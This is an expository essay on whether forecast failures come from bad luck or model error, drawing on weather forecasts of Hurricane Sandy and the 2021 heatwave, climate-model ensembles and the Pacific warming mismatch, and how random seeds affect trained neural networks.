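The start may still have contributed to the failure. Whether it did depends on the top-right cell, the American scheme run from the European start. If that run had also sent the storm out to sea, the scheme alone would explain the disagreement. If it had brought the storm ashore, the failure would have required both faults, since fixing either one would have prevented it, and it would make no sense to assign each a percentage of the error. The satellite experiments and the studies of single-model ensembles make this second possibility plausible, but they don't use the American scheme with the European start.

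The top-left and bottom-left cells also come from different models. Ideally, all four forecasts would use the same model and differ only in convection scheme and starting conditions. Bassill's four start times all belong to one storm, so they count as one case in estimating how often the convection scheme makes a difference.

Some changes to the model did not have this effect. Magnusson and colleagues ran ECMWF's model from the same analysis at grid spacings from 5 to 150 kilometres. Every version forecast a landfall, though the coarser ones moved the storm more slowly. They also ran a 50-member ensemble with normal Atlantic sea temperatures instead of the unusually warm ones of October 2012. The storm was weaker, with a central pressure 5 to 10 hectopascals higher, but its track hardly changed.

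A longer record suggests that Sandy wasn't an isolated accident for the American model. *Examination of GFS Medium-Range Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts in the North Atlantic* covers 287 seven-day forecasts from 2012 to 2014. It counts a forecast as a bust if its track error was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Even an excellent model would probably have some busts by this definition, because the threshold depends on the model's own errors. The total of 25, or about 9%, is therefore less informative than what the busts had in common. In 13 of them, the model turned the storm into the middle latitudes too early or too sharply. Five of those 13 were for Sandy and five were for Hurricane Isaac, two months earlier.

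The 13 forecasts cover only four storms. Still, the same mistake in four storms is harder to attribute to luck than 13 unrelated mistakes would be. ECMWF's record on these storms, which is missing here, would serve as a control by showing whether the storms were difficult for every model.

### Searching for a start that works

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest reached 49.6 °C and broke Canada's temperature record by 4.6 degrees. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) compares machine-learning forecasts of the event with ECMWF's conventional ones. The machine-learning models are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one.

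The errors depended mainly on the day being forecast. All the models made their largest errors at the peak of the heatwave, and forecasts for the same day tended to do badly whatever day they had started from. A single unlucky start would instead have produced poor forecasts for several days in a row while forecasts from other starts did well. The bad-luck explanation therefore looks weak here, although starts on neighbouring days are similar and so aren't independent.

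Someone could still say that a slightly different start would have given a good forecast. One successful start would be enough to support that claim, so we can test it by searching for one. In a 2024 study, Vonich and Hakim searched for a start from which GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, would have predicted the heatwave. They describe the result in their 2025 paper on a later, larger search, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*.

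They begin with the start from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and the successor to ERA-Interim. They run the forecast and measure its error against what actually happened. Then they work backwards through the neural network to calculate how a small change to each starting value would alter that error. The basic step is

new start = old start − η × (slope of the error with respect to the start)

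where η is a small number that sets the step size. They first repeat this for a two-day forecast, then add three days at a time. GraphCast starts from two maps of the whole atmosphere six hours apart, with more than ten million numbers in all, and the search can adjust every one of them.

For the heatwave, this cut the error of the ten-day forecast by 85% compared with the ordinary start. The benefit disappeared at about 22 days. They then ran 732 new searches, one for noon and one for midnight on every day of 2020. All of them succeeded, reducing the error at day ten by an average of 86%, with a range of 77% to 91%. In a subset of 61 searches that used up to 32 days of later weather, the forecasts were about as accurate at day 15 as ordinary ones at day five, and they kept some measurable skill to day 33.

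These numbers are impressive, but they aren't success rates for forecasts, because a search shows only that a good starting point exists. Measuring a failure rate requires drawing starting points at random. In the fish pond, the Freshman's map gave a good ten-week forecast from a starting density of 0.299624, although the true density was 0.3. To stay within 0.01 of the true population for all ten weeks, his starting density has to lie in a window about 0.00002 wide. If he drew starting densities evenly between 0.298 and 0.302, he would hit that window about once in 200 tries, whereas a search would find it every time. For the atmosphere, he would have to get millions of numbers right at once.

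The search for a better starting point succeeded all 732 times, which also weakens the case for bad luck in any particular failure. GraphCast had a better start available for the heatwave, but it had one for every other date tested too, including dates when the ordinary forecast was good. By the reasoning used earlier for single failures, a result that is equally likely whether or not the original start was unusual can't help decide whether the original start was unusual.

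A failed search would have been more informative, because when a thorough search finds no starting conditions that match the observations, a bad start can't explain the model's failure. Judd and Smith's 2004 argument implies that the search will fail for any model with the wrong dynamics if it has to match a long enough stretch of observations.

Vonich and Hakim's searches with GraphCast greatly reduced the error but never removed it. Ten times as many steps brought no appreciable improvement, and the remaining error doubled about every six days. These results are consistent with Judd and Smith, as one would expect if the model can follow the atmosphere only for a limited time. This isn't proof, because limits of the search method or of the reconstructed weather could also leave some error.

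### When a good forecast needs a wrong start

The pond example also illustrates the main objection to searching for a starting condition in hindsight. The Freshman's successful starting condition was slightly wrong, and it worked because its error cancelled the error in his map. A search that only minimises forecast error can select a starting condition like this as readily as one closer to the truth.

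To check for such compensation, Vonich and Hakim ran a second machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, from GraphCast's improved starting conditions. Conditions closer to the real atmosphere should help both models, but conditions that cancel GraphCast's errors should help only GraphCast. In the heatwave study, Pangu-Weather's day-ten forecast improved by a similar amount, so they suggested that model error wasn't critical.

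In the 732 later cases, the new starting conditions reduced the error at day four by an average of 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's improvement was largest on that day, and some of its forecasts got worse. The heatwave seems to have been an unusually favourable case, and Vonich and Hakim now conclude that the search corrects a mixture of errors in the starting conditions and errors in the model.

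Although 21 is about a third of 62, the test isn't clean enough to show that a third of the gain was genuine. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting maps and leaves out some of the variables, and Vonich and Hakim had to convert the starts to a finer grid. These differences could hide a real improvement. But both models were trained on ERA5 and may share mistakes, and a start that cancels a shared mistake would improve both forecasts without being more accurate.

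There is some evidence that part of the correction was real. The changes were about as large as typical analysis errors. On average, they strengthened the rising air near the equator and the sinking air in the subtropics, a circulation that other studies had found to be too weak in ERA5. But adding the average change to every set of starting conditions reduced the forecast error by only 1–2%, so most of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date. When Vonich and Hakim repeated 12 searches with a different reconstruction of the weather, the gains were as large or slightly larger, so GraphCast's training on ERA5 doesn't explain the results. But the repeat still used GraphCast, so it can't rule out that the changes compensated for the model's own errors.

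The improved forecasts stayed better than the ordinary ones until about day 30, although the 732 searches used only the first 14 days of weather after each start. This may not be independent confirmation, because it has a simpler explanation. The search had kept the model close to the real weather up to day 14, and from then on the model behaved much like a new forecast with a fairly small starting error. Such a forecast would keep some skill for about two more weeks even if the original start had been wrong.

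The remaining dispute is about how quickly small errors grow. Meteorologists have long put the limit of useful day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks, because tiny disturbances grow and eventually spoil the large-scale pattern. Sidik's *AI meets its match* summarises a study by Selz and Craig, which found that small disturbances grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in the real atmosphere. The fastest growth usually comes from thunderstorms and rain. The slower growth in AI models makes little difference to everyday forecasts at present, because measurement errors are still much larger than these disturbances.

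To extend their searches for better starting conditions beyond 14 days, Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic. The necessary adjustments had become too small for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. In the real atmosphere, the effects of a few thunderstorms might outweigh adjustments that small. GraphCast can't simulate individual thunderstorms because its grid points are about 100 kilometres apart. When Vonich and Hakim added small random disturbances to its starting conditions, the disturbances shrank at first and didn't begin doubling daily until around day three.

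They instead take this to mean that errors in small-scale weather may have only a weak effect on the large-scale pattern, and that the real atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks. They point out that their improved forecasts follow the actual weather of 2020, whereas many earlier studies compared one simulation with another. But the search was given the actual weather in advance, so it could steer a model with low sensitivity to small errors towards that weather, whether or not the real atmosphere is equally insensitive.

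They acknowledge that they cannot find such starts in real time, and they suggest trying the GraphCast starts in a conventional physics-based model. If that model's grid were fine enough to simulate thunderstorms, the test would also show whether the adjustments survive the rapid error growth that GraphCast lacks.

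## Climate trends that the models missed

Weather services can check their forecasts against a new outcome every day. Climate scientists have only one observed record of the years since 1979 to compare with their models, although they can rerun a model of that period as many times as their computing resources allow.

Greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun all push the climate from outside, and scientists call these influences forcing. The climate also varies on its own as the oceans and atmosphere exchange heat irregularly, which is known as internal variability. Both contribute to a trend over 20 or 30 years. When a model misses a trend, its defender can blame bad luck, saying that the model responds correctly to forcing but the real climate happened to vary in an unusual direction.

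Nobody can count how often natural variability would have produced the observed trend on Earth, but repeated runs of the model from different starting points can show how unusual that trend would be if the model were right.

### Thirty versions of one century

Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, describe an initial-condition large ensemble they made for this purpose. It consists of many runs of a single model with the same forcing but slightly different starting conditions. The model simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice together.

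The researchers first ran the model for several centuries with forcing fixed at its 1850 level, until the simulated climate settled. From a randomly chosen date in that run, they started a simulation of the years 1850 to 2100. They then started 28 more runs from that simulation's state on 1 January 1920, each time changing the air temperatures by random amounts of around 10⁻¹⁴ °C, about the size of the computer's rounding errors. One further run began with ocean temperatures from a day earlier or later, which made 30 members in all. Each took about three weeks on a supercomputer.

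A difference of 10⁻¹⁴ °C grows to a whole degree after about 47 doublings. In the atmosphere this happens within weeks, and the members then have different weather.

All 30 members warm by about 5 °C by 2100 under a high-emissions scenario, and they differ by only about 0.4 °C. They differ far more over shorter periods and smaller areas. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the East Coast of the United States warm by about 3 °C in one member and cool by about 3 °C in another, even though both have the same equations and the same forcing. So if a single run had predicted warming there and the real winters had cooled, bad luck could well have been the correct explanation.

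The test is whether the observed trend lies within the range of the members' trends. As with weather ensembles, even a sound model will sometimes miss. With 30 members, the probability of a miss is 2/31, or about 6.5%. Each trend gives only one result, and a single miss can lower the odds that the model is sound by a factor of at most about 15.

Kay and colleagues point out that it is a mistake to compare the observations with the ensemble average. Averaging 30 runs cancels most of the chance variation, so the average is smoother than the observed record or any single run.

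### The slower warming after 1998

After 1998 the Earth's surface seemed to warm more slowly than before, and much more slowly than in the models. In a 2013 commentary, excerpted in *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years* (Curry, 2013), John Fyfe, Nathan Gillett and Francis Zwiers compared the observations with 117 runs of 37 models. From 1993 to 2012 the surface warmed by 0.14 ± 0.06 °C per decade, while the simulations averaged 0.30 ± 0.02 °C. From 1998 to 2012 it warmed by 0.05 ± 0.08 °C per decade, while the simulations averaged 0.21 ± 0.03 °C.

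In the conference abstract *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*, Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers (2014) considered several explanations for the gap between modelled and observed warming, including bad luck (internal variability), errors in the forcing, and errors in the models' response to it. They report that, according to statistical tests, internal variability was unlikely to account for the gap.

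Those tests depend on how one treats the disagreement between models. Fyfe's slides, *The Global Warming Hiatus*, list two possible assumptions. Under one, the real climate is interchangeable with any of the models, so it may differ from their average by as much as a typical model does. Under the other, the models are interchangeable only with each other, so the observations must be closer to the average to count as consistent with the models. Neither assumption is obviously right, because the spread among 117 runs of 37 models comes from both internal variability and differences in the models' equations.

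An ensemble made with one model avoids that problem. Kay and colleagues found that the recently observed 10- and 20-year trends fell within the spread of their 30 members, towards the lower end. But they pooled the trends from every starting year between 1990 and 2009, which gives 600 overlapping trends of each length, some running as late as 2028. The observed slowdown therefore counted as within the range if it resembled a simulated slowdown from a different decade. The comparison shows that the model can produce such a slowdown, but not how often it does so in the years when the real one occurred.

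The longer record supports the models' defenders. PCIC, the research institute that Zwiers directed, notes that the same models successfully simulated the rate of warming from 1900 to 2012. In 2015 Jochem Marotzke and Piers Forster examined every 15-year period since 1900 and found that the models did not systematically warm too fast. They attributed most of the differences over 15 years to internal variability. *Claims that climate models overestimate warming are “unfounded”, study shows* (Pidcock, 2015) reports their rejection of the charge that models routinely overestimate warming. Checking every period is the closest the real record allows to repeated runs from different starting points, though 113 years contain only seven non-overlapping 15-year periods.

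In 2013, Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie proposed that a cool eastern tropical Pacific had slowed global surface warming. They made a climate model's sea surface temperatures in that region match observations and left the rest of the model free, and the model reproduced the slowdown. A cool Pacific surface can hold down the global average temperature for a decade or more while heat collects deeper in the ocean.

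Like the search for better starting conditions for the 2021 heatwave, this experiment gives the model part of the outcome it is meant to reproduce. It can show that the rest of the model responds properly to a cool Pacific, but not how often the model's own Pacific would cool that much. None of the 30 members in the ensemble of Kay and colleagues matched the size of the observed cooling in the eastern tropical Pacific, so something else must have contributed to the slowdowns those members produced.

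The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged in 2013 that internal variability and a weaker rise in forcing had contributed about equally to the slowdown. Small volcanic eruptions and low solar activity had reduced the forcing. The forcing's share of the slowdown isn't bad luck in the sense used here, because a model given accurate volcanic and solar data should have reproduced it. Many of the simulations had used observed forcing only up to 2005 and a scenario after that.

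Measurement error also accounted for some of the gap. The temperature records had poor coverage of the Arctic, which was warming quickly, and the improved records available to the IPCC by 2021 show more warming over 1998–2012 than the earlier ones. In *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (2016), Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, including Kosaka and Xie, disagreed with people who had concluded that there was never a slowdown.

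Bad luck now looks like a large part of the explanation for the slowdown. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) count the long-term rise in global temperature as a success for the models. They add that the models tend to produce this rise with more warming in the tropical Pacific than has occurred.

### The part of the Pacific that didn't warm

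Trade winds along the equator in the Pacific push warm surface water west towards Indonesia and draw cold water up in the east, so the eastern side is several degrees cooler. Most models predict that greenhouse gases will warm the east faster and shrink this difference. Since 1979 the difference has grown instead, because the west has warmed and parts of the east have cooled.

Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Part of the Pacific Ocean Is Not Warming as Expected. Why?* is an interview about research that Richard Seager's group published in 2019. It reports that the cold water along the equator warmed by 0.4 °C or less over six decades, while the median model showed it warming by at least 0.8 °C.

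This mismatch appeared in all ten 60-year periods ending between 2008 and 2017, and it grew. This counts somewhat against bad luck, because a chance mismatch should come and go as the start and end years change. But the ten periods are closer to one trial than to ten, because even the first and last share 51 of their 60 years.

Counting runs gives better evidence. Simpson and colleagues report that of 495 model runs, only one (0.2%) matches the average of the observational records for the change in the east–west difference, and 20 (4%) exceed the lowest of those records. How often the runs produce a history like the real one therefore depends on which measurements are right. The models also contributed different numbers of runs, so neither percentage is the failure rate of any particular model.

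By 2022, sixteen models had large ensembles covering 1979 to 2020. None of their 598 runs matched the observed size of both the change in the Pacific and the cooling of the Southern Ocean. Seager, Henderson and Cane (2022) found that the observed trends still fell at the far edge of the range of the newest generation of models, or beyond it. *Remote Influences of Land Surface Temperature and their Implications* (2026) reports that only a few of the ten runs of a newer model, CM4X, show cooling in the southeastern tropical Pacific.

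Some earlier studies found that models could reproduce the trend, but they looked at different periods. Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026, *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*) therefore checked every period of 20 years or longer between 1870 and 2024, using five observational records and 337 runs from 14 large ensembles. The models failed to match many of the long trends, especially those that ended recently.

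Byrne and colleagues also found that the models that did match the long trends did so because they had too much internal variability, which compensated for a response to forcing in the wrong direction. Suppose the observed east–west difference grew by 0.3 °C, but it shrinks by 0.1 °C on average in each of two models. If the first model's runs have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the observation is four standard deviations from the average and the model fails the test. If the second model's runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the observation is only two away and the model barely passes. The second model predicts the effect of greenhouse gases no better than the first, and it may simulate natural fluctuations worse.

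The real Pacific may fluctuate more than it does in most models, which would make the observed trend an ordinary fluctuation. The mismatch would then be a model error rather than bad luck, because a model with too little variability is wrong about the climate. Simpson and colleagues list this among five possible causes of a mismatch, along with a wrong response to forcing, wrong forcing data, errors in the observations and flaws in the method of comparison.

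If the cooling in the eastern tropical Pacific is a natural fluctuation, it should eventually reverse, and the region should catch up with warming elsewhere. If greenhouse gases or other forcing caused it, it could last much longer, and projections of rainfall and storms in many parts of the world would need to change. According to *Robust impact of tropical Pacific SST trends on global and regional circulation*, the mismatch between models and observations also affects the global average temperature and the planet's energy balance.

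Jnglin Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Pacific trend discrepancies*, tried to determine whether the mismatch came mostly from internal variability or from forcing. They used statistical methods that estimate the effect of forcing from a single history. They could check these methods on large ensembles, where the average over many runs gives the correct answer, before applying them to the real record. Methods with steadier estimates carried over more of the models' biases and attributed the mismatch mostly to internal variability, while noisier methods with less of this bias attributed it mostly to forcing.

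Jnglin Wills and colleagues trust the second group more, because the first relies on the disputed models to identify a forced trend. This seems right, but noisy methods can be badly wrong about any one history, and there is only one to apply them to. Bad luck alone looks unlikely to explain why the models missed the long Pacific trend, but it is still unclear whether they respond wrongly to forcing or produce too little variability.

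### A single run that matched

In February 2026, *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy* (Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues) reported a simulation that finally reproduced the pattern. It used the ICON model with a grid of 5 kilometres in the ocean and 10 in the atmosphere, much finer than usual. Between 1979 and 2014, the simulated sea surface cooled in both the Southern Ocean and the southeastern tropical Pacific, as the real one did.

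The researchers had only one run, so its success might be luck. To test this, they compared it with 100 members of their institute's conventional model. The run's combination of trends in the two regions fell outside the area that should contain 99% of the members' combinations. They also ran ICON for 110 years with forcing fixed at the 1950 level, to see how often such cooling arises on its own. The first run's combination was barely inside the area that should contain 95% of the trends from this fixed-forcing run.

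Kang and colleagues describe cooling of this size as extremely rare in the second check and conclude that internal variability alone is unlikely to explain it. "Extremely rare" is too strong for a result just inside a 95% limit, which would come up about once in 20 tries. They drew 5,000 samples to find that limit, but 110 years contain only three separate 36-year periods, so the limit is not very precise.

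A few more runs of the historical period from different starting points would be much more informative. If ICON matched the observations in only 1% of its runs, the probability of two or more matches in ten new runs would be 0.4%, so two matches would make luck an implausible explanation.

The best evidence that the run was more than luck comes from the processes it simulates. Its grid is fine enough to simulate ocean eddies, swirling currents a few tens of kilometres across that carry heat towards Antarctica. In the run this transport weakens and part of the Southern Ocean cools. Winds carry the cooling towards the equator, where low clouds form over the cooler water, reflect sunlight and cool the water further. Kang and colleagues checked this last step separately and found that the link between sea temperature and cloud in ICON is 33% weaker than observed, but stronger than in most conventional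 models. That comparison draws on many fluctuations in cloud and sea temperature, so it doesn't depend on one 36-year trend.

Kang and colleagues cite a comparison of seven other high-resolution models in which a finer grid did not consistently improve the pattern. The next step, according to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*, is to find out which features of ICON made the difference.

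### Rounding errors and different oceans

An ensemble can show how unusual a history is only among runs from the starting states it covers. All 30 members of Kay and colleagues' ensemble began in 1920 with almost exactly the same ocean. The effects of a starting state fade within weeks in the atmosphere but can last thousands of years in the deep ocean. If the ocean of 1920 was in an unusual state that affected trends decades later, all 30 members could have missed the observed trend for the same reason. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble doesn't sample the variability that comes from different ocean states.

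Adding ensemble members would not fix this, because a thousand changes of 10⁻¹⁴ °C to the initial air temperature would produce a thousand different sequences of weather, all starting from the same ocean state.

The long run with fixed 1850 forcing can show how much this matters, because it passes through many ocean states over more than 1,000 years. Kay and colleagues compared how much 34-year trends in winter air temperature vary within that run and between the 30 members. The two rarely differed significantly in any region, so the shared ocean doesn't seem to have narrowed the ensemble's spread of winter air temperature trends much. The same may not hold for the surface of the tropical Pacific or the Southern Ocean, where slow currents have more influence.

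Another project with the same family of models deliberately varied the ocean's starting state. Yeager (2018), in *Decadal Prediction Large Ensemble Project*, describes 62 ensembles, one starting on 1 November of each year from 1954 to 2015, with the ocean and sea ice set from observations. Each has 40 members that differ by rounding errors in the atmosphere, for 2,480 runs in total. For questions about the ocean's starting state, the sample size is closer to 62, and smaller still because each year's ocean resembles the next. The runs last just over ten years, so they can test decade-long forecasts but not a trend that took forty years to develop.

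### Picking the region because it looked bad

People discuss the eastern Pacific because the models got it wrong. Anyone who searches a map of the whole world for the worst mismatch will usually find one, even if the model is perfect.

Suppose a sound model gives each region a range that should contain the observed trend 95% of the time. With 20 independent regions, the chance that all 20 trends fall inside their ranges is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one falls outside.

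| Independent regions examined | Chance that at least one falls outside its 95% range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

To keep the risk of a false alarm across 20 regions at 5%, each region needs a range wide enough that, if the model is sound, the observed trend falls outside it only about once in 390 times. The full range of a 30-member ensemble is too narrow, because the observed trend would fall outside it once in 15 or 16 times even if the model were sound. A range based only on ranking the members would need almost 800 of them.

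The same problem applies to the choice of period. Among the seven separate 15-year periods since 1900, there is a 30% chance that at least one falls outside its 95% range. Starting the trend in 1998 also makes the slowdown look larger, because a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, made that year exceptionally hot.

After this correction, the strength of the evidence from the Pacific mismatch depends on the measurements. Suppose somebody had picked the Pacific as the most extreme of 20 independent regions, counting only errors in the same direction. The chance of finding a mismatch this large by luck would be about 4% based on the one run in 495, but about 56% based on the 20 runs in 495, which is no evidence against bad luck. These figures are only a rough guide, because neighbouring seas warm and cool together and so real regions aren't independent.

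A better correction repeats the whole search on data where the answer is known. Climate scientists have done this for ocean temperatures and air pressures from 1979 to 2020. They first had a computer find the pattern that most clearly separated the observations from the models. None of the 598 model runs had a trend in that pattern as large as the observed one, but the computer had chosen the pattern to make that difference large. The scientists then repeated the search with single model runs in place of the observations. Internal variability alone produced a trend that large over the whole period in less than 4% of cases. This is still evidence against luck, though much weaker than finding none in 598 runs.

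Measuring how much of the map the models got wrong avoids having to choose a region. The observed trends in sea temperature were more than two standard deviations from the average of the models across 12% of the globe, when about 5% would be normal. For air pressure, the figure was 8%. Nearby areas are correlated, so some excess could be due to chance, but the excess in sea temperature is large.

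The cleanest way to avoid this selection effect is to test a mismatch on data from after scientists noticed it. They had identified the Pacific mismatch by 1997, and it did not clearly continue in the data up to 2020. In trends starting in 1995 or later, the difference between west and east shrank slightly, well within the range of the models. This doesn't show that the models are right, because internal variability can hide a forced trend of either sign over 25 years. But the evidence against them depends heavily on the decades in which people first noticed the problem.

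## Neural networks trained again from other random seeds

Developers of neural networks have an advantage over climate scientists because they can repeat the whole training process and check each result against known answers. They also know exactly how the starting points are distributed, because the computer draws them at random by a rule the developers wrote.

### What a seed fixes

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on that batch, much as Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting weather.

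The seed is the number from which the computer generates its random choices. It determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and reward, the seed also determines the random actions the network tries. Those actions affect what the network learns from next, so an early random action can change all the later data.

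Once the order of the examples and all other random choices are fixed, each set of weights determines the next, just as each fish density did in the pond. The starting weights are then an initial condition in the strict sense. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how much they matter. They copied a network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same change made just 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, so the doubling arithmetic from the pond doesn't apply.

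The order of the training examples affects every step of training, so it is more like the forcing in a climate model than an initial condition. Most studies change the order and the starting weights together. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), however, three runs with different seeds all used the same order, because the software never passed the seed to the part that shuffles the data. The reported spread therefore leaves out variation due to the order of the examples.

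Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same network either. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, retrained a language model twice from its original seed. The new models refused a noticeably different set of harmful requests, almost as different as if the seed had changed. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding errors are enough to start a divergence. (A finished model's test score can also vary from one test run to the next, as *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found, but that is a separate source of chance.)

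### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm to train a simulated cheetah to run. They repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard statistical test put the probability of a difference that large at 0.0016 if only chance was at work. A comparison of two algorithms with five runs each could therefore show an apparent improvement that came only from the seeds.

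That probability is too small to take literally. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided split has a chance of 1 in 126, or about 0.8%. Getting a smaller probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution, such as a bell curve. But the warning still applies, because researchers routinely relied on so few runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

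### A hundred networks with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found variation between training runs that the usual test didn't reveal. Each of their 100 runs started with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT differed between runs.

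On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues also gave them a harder test, built from sentences on which simple word-matching fails. One kind swaps the subject and the object. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. Scores on the swapped sentences ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would have given 50%.

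The developer of a network that scored 0% instead of 66% could fairly blame the seed, since other seeds did far better. But bad luck can't explain why none of the 100 networks handled these sentences reliably. If the pass mark had been 70%, all of them would have failed, and by the rule of three no more than about 3% of seeds would pass.

Some failures on the standard test also have nothing to do with the seed. All 100 networks got the same 526 of the test's 9,815 questions wrong. Some of those questions have doubtful official answers, and others require counting or knowledge of the world.

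A later analysis, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), describes two groups among the 100 networks. One made some use of sentence structure, while the other relied on something close to matching words. The groups lie in separate basins, meaning regions of low error with a ridge of higher error between them. So a small difference at the start seems to have determined which method a network learned, rather than only adding noise.

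### When the test leaves the behaviour open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. The standard test doesn't distinguish between these networks, so arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one the developer gets.

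Other failures come from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the suspicious spots in the training photographs. A new seed probably wouldn't fix that, since using the ink improves the score. Retraining helps to distinguish the two kinds of failure. A fault that appears in every run probably comes from the data or the design, while one that appears only in some runs is a behaviour that the training procedure doesn't determine.

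Underspecification can ruin a forecast even when the equations are exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a simulated epidemic, which they forecast with the same equations that generated it. The model has two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a patient stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate

growth rate = β − 1/*D*

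and the early case counts reveal only this difference. Many pairs of values fit the counts equally well, and the pair that the computer settles on depends on where it starts searching.

The values in this table follow from the same equations as their paper, but are not taken from it. In every row, infections grow by about 10% a day at first.

| Days infectious (*D*) | Transmission rate (β) | Share of population infected at the peak |
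|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 30% |

The Freshman in the pond had the wrong equation, so even an exact start couldn't help him. This forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 70 even with the right equations, because of where the fitting began. Refitting from a thousand starting values would reveal the problem, but to solve it he needs another kind of data, such as how long patients stay infectious.

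Bad luck is a less reassuring explanation for a failure in a neural network than in a weather model. A weather model starts from new conditions every day, so the effect of a bad start soon passes. A developer who releases a single network draws its random seed once, and every user gets the resulting network. If 10% of seeds produce a dangerous flaw, there is a 10% chance that every user has a flawed network for as long as it is in use.

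The developer can't avoid such a failure by choosing the network with the best score on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts eye pressure from genes, varying which of several near-equivalent genetic markers each version used. They trained the models mostly on data from British patients. The models' ranking on British test data had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on other patients (1 would mean the same order). A failure can therefore be bad luck for one network and still show that the developer's test was inadequate.

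### Fifty language models and two bad runs

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied how much the seed matters when a language model is trained from scratch. They added 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches.

Training was largely stable, with models of the same size reaching similar accuracy and learning at about the same pace. Their answers to individual questions were much less consistent. Agreement between two fully trained models of the same size was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

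Two of the 50 runs failed, with sudden jumps in training error and drops in accuracy, and both were at the largest size. The failure rate was 4% overall, 20% at the largest size and zero among the 40 smaller models. If size made no difference, two failures would both be in the largest group only about 4% of the time. This suggests that larger models are riskier, but two failures are too few to be sure.

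Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy on some task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. That rule can find only rare failures. If three of the ten runs had collapsed equally badly while the other seven scored alike, none would have counted as outliers, because the three would have lowered the average and widened the spread. The jumps in training error are better evidence because they don't depend on how the other runs did. A criterion fixed in advance, such as a minimum accuracy, would also avoid the problem.

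### Reasoning and safety training

Developers usually train a language model further after this first stage, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to a question and training makes the successful ones more likely. Recent repeats of this stage mostly show modest differences in average scores. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), coding scores across three seeds had a standard deviation of at most about half a percentage point for a model with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models that look up information while reasoning, using five seeds for each method. Their average scores had standard deviations of about 0.8 points, but their scores on a test with only 125 questions had standard deviations of 2.2 to 2.8 points.

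Three runs give a poor estimate of spread. If their standard deviation is 1 point, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.5 to 6 points. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two starting versions of a model that reads images and text. Over three seeds each, one version had a standard deviation of 0.19 points and the other 1.08. Two equally variable versions would differ this much about 6% of the time, so the apparent difference in reliability may be due to chance.

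Sometimes the spread between seeds is as large as the effect researchers want to measure. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve other language models. With one agent, the resulting model's coding score averaged 63.9 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.9, while the original model scored 65.0. Three such runs are too few to tell whether the agent made the model better or worse at coding.

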